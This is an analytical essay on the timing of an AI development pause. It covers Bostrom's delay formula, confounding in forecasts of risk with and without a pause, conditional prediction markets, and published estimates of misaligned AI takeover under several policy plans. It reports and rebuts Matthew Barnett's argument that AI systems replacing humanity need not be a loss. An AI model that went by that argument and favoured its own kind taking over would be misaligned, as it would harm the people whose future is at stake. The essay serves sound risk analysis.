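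The calculation relies on the total view in population ethics, according to which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever enjoys it. Creating a happy person then counts as much as giving an existing person the same amount of happiness. Matthew Barnett objects to several of the calculation's assumptions. One is that value grows in proportion to resources, without diminishing returns. Another is that present people are replaceable, so that their deaths make the outcome no worse if equally happy people take their place. A third is that a civilization that waited a million years would be as good as one that didn't. That is an odd assumption for anyone who fears that AI will get human values slightly wrong, since a million years of cultural change could alter those values too. This last objection is strong against a very long delay but has little force against a delay of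 20 years.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence uses a person-affecting view, which in his version counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

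Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase the average number of years left whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%.

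People can also launch later, after more safety work. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), and m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

If the risk is 20% today and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives a delay of about eight months, by which time the risk has fallen to 18.6%. After that, more life-years are lost to ordinary deaths than further safety work saves. The delay makes little difference even to the people who wait, adding less than one year to an average of about 1,120 years of life. If people discount future years by 3% annually, the best delay is 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good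 as life now, it is best to launch immediately.

### Why the pause comes late

The fixed rate of 10% a year doesn't account for differences between stages of development. Before a powerful system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Bostrom expects fast progress once they have the system, because they can test it directly and use it to help. He then expects progress to slow as they run out of easy improvements.

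In a hypothetical example, a finished system carries a 20% risk, and safety work cuts that risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three months, 30% a year for the next 12, and 10% a year after that. By Bostrom's formula, ignoring discounting, waiting is worthwhile while the risk is above 2% in the first period, 6% in the second and 18.6% in the third. The risk falls to 14.8% after three months and to 10.4% after 15, which is below the third threshold, so the best pause lasts 15 months. A 15-month pause before the system existed, with progress at 10% a year, would have lowered the risk only to 17.5%.

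In some of his scenarios, it is even worth hurrying to reach the finished system to spend more of the available time with it. OpenAI did something like a late pause in September 2026, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. Anthropic's six-week postponement came before pretraining, when its researchers had only earlier models to study.

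Bostrom would let test results determine the length of the pause. In one version of his model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers test it each time they have cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails each test 30% of the time. These tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

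### Opposite advice from the same estimates

Suppose two people agree on all the facts. The risk of launching today is 20%, safety work cuts it by 10% a year, and other existential dangers add 0.1% a year. One of them counts only people now alive and launches after eight months. The other holds the total view, on which a few decades' delay loses almost no value, so she launches when humanity's chance of survival is highest, which is after 29 years by Binder's rule from earlier.

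| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | 81% | 96% |
| Share of people now alive who live until the launch | 98% | 48% |
| Average remaining life of people now alive | 1,121 years | 692 years |

In one forecast, waiting raises humanity's chance of survival by 15 percentage points but shortens the average living person's expected life by more than 400 years. More safety research would not settle the disagreement over which matters more, because both figures come from the same forecast. If the risk today were 5%, prioritising living people's life expectancy would mean launching at once, while prioritising humanity's survival would mean waiting 16 years. At 50% risk, the recommended delays would be 9 and 38 years. Both views favour delay when the risk is high enough. On these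 numbers, they differ most sharply when the risk is below about 19%, where they disagree about whether to wait at all.

### Objections to the case for haste

The shorter delay depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of the world's population, because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. Using the actual rate raises the best delay in the example from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but the correction still removes the case for launching within months.

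Medicine could lower the death rate without superintelligence, and halving Bostrom's figure of 2.5% would raise the best delay from eight months to six and a half years. He examines a sudden fall in mortality when powerful systems arrive and finds that it lengthens the best pause, though not dramatically at a 3% discount rate. Critics object that he never estimates how likely such medical advances are over the next few decades, and that he leaves out preserving people's brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. He agrees that progress on either would favour waiting longer, but notes that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation.

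In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with much of his thinking about AI, objects that the model measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want, even though many care about future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also faults the paper for never mentioning consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Older and sicker people could reply that nobody has asked for their consent to a pause either. But a later majority could reverse a pause, unlike an extinction.

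Häggström is especially alarmed that an immediate launch is sometimes optimal in the model even at a 95% risk of doom. In the simplest version, that happens only if safety work cuts the risk by less than 0.06% a year, which makes waiting nearly useless. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the optimal wait is about 15 years. The result at a 50% risk is more troubling, because launching at once is optimal whenever safety work cuts the risk by less than about 2.3% a year.

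Bostrom has said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that he wanted to work out what one part of a more complicated morality implies. His critics reply that many readers will remember his surgery analogy but forget that the argument covers only that part of morality. The view has serious defenders, who think morality is about making people happy rather than making more happy people. It also has hard consequences, since a strict version would approve of giving everyone alive a very long and happy life on condition that no further generation was ever born.

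Most people probably hold a view in between, and even a small sacrifice for future generations makes the recommended wait much longer. One reader of the paper suggested supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. In the example above, they would then wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be 6.4% instead of 18.6%.

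### If AI systems inherit the future

Matthew Barnett has also challenged the case for delay on the total view's own terms. He argues that AI systems that replaced humanity, unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, might continue civilization, and their lives might be worth as much as ours. Someone who cares impartially about all well-being therefore cannot treat an AI takeover as the loss of the entire future. Barnett concludes that the usual argument for delay rests on a preference for the human species. Without that preference, he thinks, the main question is how delay affects people now alive, and faster AI is a good bet for them if they put the risk of extinction below about 15%.

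Critics answer that nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or would value anything that makes a life good. Barnett considers the uncertainty symmetrical, because an AI civilization might be much better or much worse than ours, and he asks for evidence before anyone assumes the worst.

The total view is so sensitive to small differences in value that his conclusion holds only if an AI civilization and a human one would be worth almost exactly the same. Suppose an AI civilization would be worth 90% as much as a human one. Lowering the risk of takeover by 15 percentage points then saves 1.5% of the future's value, which by Bostrom's 2003 rule is still worth a delay of 15 million years. If it would be worth 110% as much, the same reasoning favours letting the takeover happen, and few people who call themselves impartial would accept that. The interests of people alive now decide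 the question only if the expected values are almost equal, or if one gives up the total view.

A pause also keeps a choice open, because people who remained in charge could study whether AI systems have experiences and later decide to share the future with them or hand it over. If AI systems took over first and turned out to feel nothing, nobody would be left to undo the takeover. Barnett's argument does not apply if AI helped cause a war or engineered disease that killed everyone and left no successors.

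## Estimating risk with and without a pause

Comparing a pause with continued development requires estimating the risk of catastrophe under each. Forecasters can estimate how likely a catastrophe is if a pause happens and how likely it is if none does, but the difference between those estimates is usually not the effect of the pause. The futures in which a pause happens also differ from the rest in other ways that change the risk.

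### Why worlds that pause look safer

Imagine 100 ways the world could turn out. In 50 careful worlds, companies test their systems thoroughly and governments take warnings seriously. Existential risk in these worlds is 20% without a pause and 10% with one. In the other 50 worlds, which are careless, the risk is 60% without a pause and 50% with one. A careful world has an 80% chance of pausing, and a careless one has a 10% chance.

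| | Number of worlds | Risk in each | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, pauses | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Careless, pauses | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Careful, does not pause | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Careless, does not pause | 45 | 60% | 27 |

The 45 worlds that pause have 6.5 catastrophes, a risk of 14%. The 55 that don't pause have 29, a risk of 53%. Forecasters who knew all this would correctly report a gap of 38 percentage points. Yet a pause lowers the risk by only 10 points in any world. Imposing a pause on all 100 worlds would result in a risk of 30%, and preventing pauses everywhere would result in a risk of 40%. The other 28 points arise because 89% of the worlds that pause are careful, compared with 18% of the rest.

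The mistake could change what someone does with their career. Suppose a researcher's safety project lowers the risk by 0.2 points, and she could instead run a campaign that makes a pause one percentage point more likely. The forecasts imply that the campaign would lower the risk by 0.38 points, so she should switch. But it would actually lower the risk by only 0.1 points, so she should stay with her project.

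The bias can also make a pause look harmful. Suppose the risks are the same, but worlds pause mainly because they are in danger, so the safer half pauses 10% of the time and the more dangerous half 80%. The forecast risk would then be 46% with a pause and 27% without. A pause that lowers the risk by 10 points would appear to raise it by about 18. An opponent of a pause who cited those figures would make the same error as the advocate who cited the 38-point reduction.

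A pause may also achieve less in the worlds that would not have chosen it. If careless worlds waste most of the extra time and gain only 2 points from it, the average gain across all 100 worlds is 6 points. But a campaigner can only change the 55 worlds that would not otherwise pause, and 45 of those are careless, so the average gain among the 55 is about 3.5 points.

### Observing a pause and causing one

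The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. In the example, P(catastrophe | pause), the chance of catastrophe given that we observe a pause, is 14%. P(catastrophe | do(pause)), the chance if somebody makes a pause happen whatever the world was like beforehand, is 30%. To calculate the second figure, we average the risk with a pause across the kinds of world, weighting each kind by how common it is overall rather than among worlds that pause.

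The blogger Dynomight gives an example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little.

News about a pause has the same double meaning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare's podcast in August 2026 that he found the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* very encouraging. If the letter is a sign that 60 of the 100 worlds are careful rather than 50, the chance of a pause rises from 45% to 52%, and the overall risk falls from 35.5% to 30.8%. The extra pauses account for only 0.7 points of that fall. The risk would fall by the other 4 points even if nobody paused, because careful worlds are safer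 with or without a pause.

Campaigners could fairly reply that they win pauses by persuading people rather than by decree, and that persuaded people are more careful in general. In the example, making a careless world careful lowers its risk from 59% to 12%, counting the pauses that each kind of world chooses for itself. A 1% chance of converting a careless world therefore lowers risk by 0.47 percentage points, while a 1% chance of forcing a pause on it lowers risk by 0.1. Which figure applies depends on what the campaign would change, and a campaign that won a pause through a narrow legislative deal would probably change few minds.

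### Can betting markets guide the decision?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. In a conditional market, the organisers refund all bets unless a second event happens. A government could run one market on catastrophe given a pause and another on catastrophe given no pause, then choose the option with the lower price. Supporters call this way of governing futarchy.

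*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) warned that prices like these would mislead. In its example, whether Kim Jong Un still rules North Korea affects both who wins an American election and whether anyone attacks America with nuclear weapons. Traders would rightly put the chance of an attack at one in three if Hillary Clinton won, even though her victory would not cause one.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. Dynomight imagines two coins and contracts that pay $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. Someone who buys a coin B contract expects other traders to find out which way the coin lands. If it always lands heads, its price rises, the organisers flip it and the buyer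 collects $1. If it always lands tails, its price falls and the buyer gets a refund. The buyer can therefore safely pay much more than 59 cents, so coin B can cost more than coin A even though it is less likely to land heads. When Bolton Bailey ran a market like this, with an announcement about coin B a day before the close, traders bid coin B far above coin A.

Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can fix this as long as the organisers cancel bets when the price is too low. Traders gain nothing from being right about cases where they get their money back, so prices need not reflect their beliefs about those cases.

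In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, agrees that prices in such cases are badly biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. The bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price but before anyone decides. He suggests letting people with inside knowledge trade, and announcing the decision just before making it. If the decision date is uncertain, the organisers can hold a new market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

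Another post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Decision Selection Bias*, suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve, since random rejections don't depend on how good a change was. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and it seems they would. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and argues that no payout rule can both reward traders for causal knowledge and let a government act on it.

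An AI pause mostly fails to meet Hanson's conditions. Governments would decide years from now, after seeing models that don't exist yet, which is the order of events he warns about. A market held in the last days before a treaty vote might avoid the bias, but researchers and labs have to choose their work long before that. Nobody will make the decision at random, and a trader who correctly bet on human extinction could not collect. Dynomight advises using conditional markets but treating them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to view sceptically. For AI, that means using markets on smaller outcomes, such as whether a model will cause a serious incident within a year.

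### One word for several events

A question such as "What is the risk if AI development pauses before 2030?" leaves the reason for the pause unspecified. That reason affects both what we can infer from the pause and what effects it has.

| What brings the pause about | What it reveals about the world | What the pause itself would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI disaster | Systems are dangerous and governments are frightened | Buy time with strong public support, under rules written in a hurry |
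| A verified treaty | The main governments can cooperate and already take the danger seriously | Stop the leading rivals together, possibly for years |
| A recession | Little about how careful anyone is | Slow chip production as well as training, and cut safety budgets |
| One lab's decision | The lab is cautious, has a lead, or has found something alarming | Delay the frontier until the next lab catches up |

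If a forecast of existential risk given a pause doesn't specify what caused the pause, it averages over the possible causes, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a pause caused by a disaster, 5% to one caused by a treaty and 5% to one caused by a recession, and puts the risk in those cases at 50%, 15% and 35%. Her risk given a pause is then about 42%. If she puts the risk without a pause at 40%, her forecasts make pausing look slightly harmful, although she thinks a world with a treaty is far safer.

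Among the causes of a pause, a recession gives forecasters the least evidence about how careful people are, so a forecast of risk given a pause caused by a recession comes closest to a causal estimate. But it is an estimate of the effect of a recession, which would differ from a treaty in nearly every other way.

### The published estimates

The AI Futures Project gives an example in which enforced limits on risk cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. This is a causal claim, since it compares the same situation with and without a policy. But it doesn't estimate the effect of a pause, because the limits would also push companies to withdraw a model they caught misbehaving, monitor their systems more closely, and choose safer but somewhat less efficient designs. The late rate of 0.1 percentage points a day includes the effects of all these measures, so it is probably too high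 for delay alone.

Eli Lifland's figures for the plans in *AI 2040* are more detailed. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports them as Lifland's median estimates, each assuming the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. The transition in the table runs from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the scenario's authors.

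| Plan | Length of transition | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: leading lab spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
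| D: near-full-speed race | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Because Lifland assumes that a government attempts Plan A, his figures are closer to Pearl's intervention than to an ordinary forecast. They should include attempts that fail. But a government that attempts Plan A is unlikely to be average. A reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* pointed out that the scenario seems to assume that political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario simply assumes the government does what the group recommends. So an estimate of the risk under Plan A might describe an ordinary president pushed into the plan or the kind of president who would choose it, and the risk is probably lower under the second president whatever the plan.

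Plan C makes the transition only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet it lowers the risk by 15 points, or about 0.4 points a day. Moving from Plan C to Plan A adds nearly five years and lowers the risk by another 32 points, or less than 0.02 points a day. The first rate is rough because the lengths are rounded, but a five-week delay alone probably would not lower the risk that much. A lab willing to give up part of its lead would also spend more on safety. Lifland expects 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A.

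Lifland gives no figure for Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier progress, so the plan closest to a plain pause is missing from the comparison.

Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, had used a similar scheme in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), ordering his plans by how much political will they require. He put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In 2026, according to Hamamoto, he put the risk at about 20% if a leading lab spends part of its lead and about 45% in a race. Because political will defines the plans, these numbers are closer to conditional forecasts than to estimates of a pause's effect. A world with enough will for ten years of cooperation would probably also have better-run labs and stricter security,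 and the 68-point gap between Plans A and E includes the effects of those differences.

Greenblatt thought efforts should go mainly into Plans C and D, rather than everyone working towards Plan A, because those are the worlds people are likely to be in. For a person deciding what to do, the chance of shifting the world from one plan to another matters as much as the difference in risk between them.

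Surveys of AI researchers provide less evidence about the effect of a pause than they seem to. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences and journals. According to The Decoder, about 35% preferred slower progress than the pace at the time, about as many preferred faster progress, and 27% were content with the current pace. The 15.6% who wanted much faster progress were three times as numerous as those who wanted much slower progress. These answers are preferences, not estimates of the risk under a pause or of how much a pause would change it. Someone might prefer a faster pace because they expect little risk, because they think a slowdown would not help, or because they want the benefits sooner. The survey also predates the break-ins of 2026, as does a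 later round of 1,580 researchers in December 2024, listed in Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*.

Many people state only a single overall probability of catastrophe, known informally as p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected figures ranging from 10 to 25% (Amodei) and about 20% (Elon Musk) to 99.99% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Geoffrey Hinton, who has given 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". Some of these people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Globaia warns that the figures also differ in time horizons and conditions. AI Impacts found that some forecasters multiply the probabilities of successive steps, some add up scenarios, and some state no method.

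Someone's p(doom) is an average of the risk they expect with a pause and the risk they expect without one, weighted by how likely they think a pause is. If their overall figure is 20%, and they think a pause is 30% likely and would come with a 10% risk, then their risk without a pause must be about 24%. Both the 10% and the 24% are conditional probabilities, so subtracting one from the other repeats the mistake in the 100-world example.

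### How much weight the figures can bear

People disagree more about the level of risk than about the effect of restraint. For a version of Plan C, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, put the risk of takeover at about 70%, while Greenblatt put it at about 20%. That 50-point gap is larger than the one between racing and a verified slowdown in Lifland's estimates. It therefore makes more sense to compare one person's estimates for a race and a pause than to mix estimates from different people, because many of one person's errors affect both figures. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

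The authors' agreement adds less confidence than agreement among strangers would, because they spent a year on the same scenario with largely the same model of how AI could take over. The survey respondents, who shared no such project, split almost evenly over the pace. Even the AI Futures Project's team disagrees about what its estimates imply for today. Some members think aggressive pacing now would clearly be good in expectation, while others think it would be neutral or weakly good. They agree that the government should test a moderate version immediately.

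One way to use such figures is to ask how much of the gap could come from selection before the decision changes. Suppose a person could either raise the chance of a verified slowdown instead of a race by half a percentage point, or do technical work that lowers the risk by 0.15 points. If the plans caused all of Lifland's 47-point gap between Plans A and D, the first option would lower the risk by about 0.235 points. It remains the better option if the plans caused at least 64% of the gap. That is a demanding condition, since the pause caused only 26% of the gap in the 100-world example. If the person could raise the chance of a slowdown by two points instead, only 16% of the gap would need to be causal, and the choice would hardly depend on who is right about selection.

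### Better estimates

The easiest improvement is to specify the pause's trigger, scope, length and participants when questioning forecasters, and to ask what would happen if the pause came about for a reason unrelated to how careful people are. Forecasters could also give separate risk estimates for careful and careless governments, along with the chance of each. Averaging the estimates, weighted by those chances, would give a causal estimate if the forecaster had thought of every important difference between worlds that pause and worlds that don't.

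Forecasters also need outcomes that they can check. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project compared its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with events and found that AI was advancing about 70 to 90% as fast as predicted. That is useful evidence about the group's forecasts of speed, but nobody can build a similar record for the risk of takeover. Forecasters could instead predict, for example, how many months of safety work it takes to halve a model's rate of serious misbehaviour, then measure how long it actually takes.

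Chance delays would help too. A power shortage or a lawsuit sometimes holds up one lab's training run for reasons unrelated to safety, and researchers could compare what that lab's safety team learned during the wait with what others learned meanwhile. Regulators could go further when they introduce the compute rules that the AI Futures Project wants to pilot, by using a lottery to decide which companies come under the rules in the first six months. A difference in safety results or incidents would then be much better evidence than a comparison with volunteers, who are probably the more careful companies. Because there are few frontier companies and they copy each other, the measured effect would be imprecise and probably too low. But the comparison would still measure what extra time achieves, which Gan had to assume and on which Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two depend.
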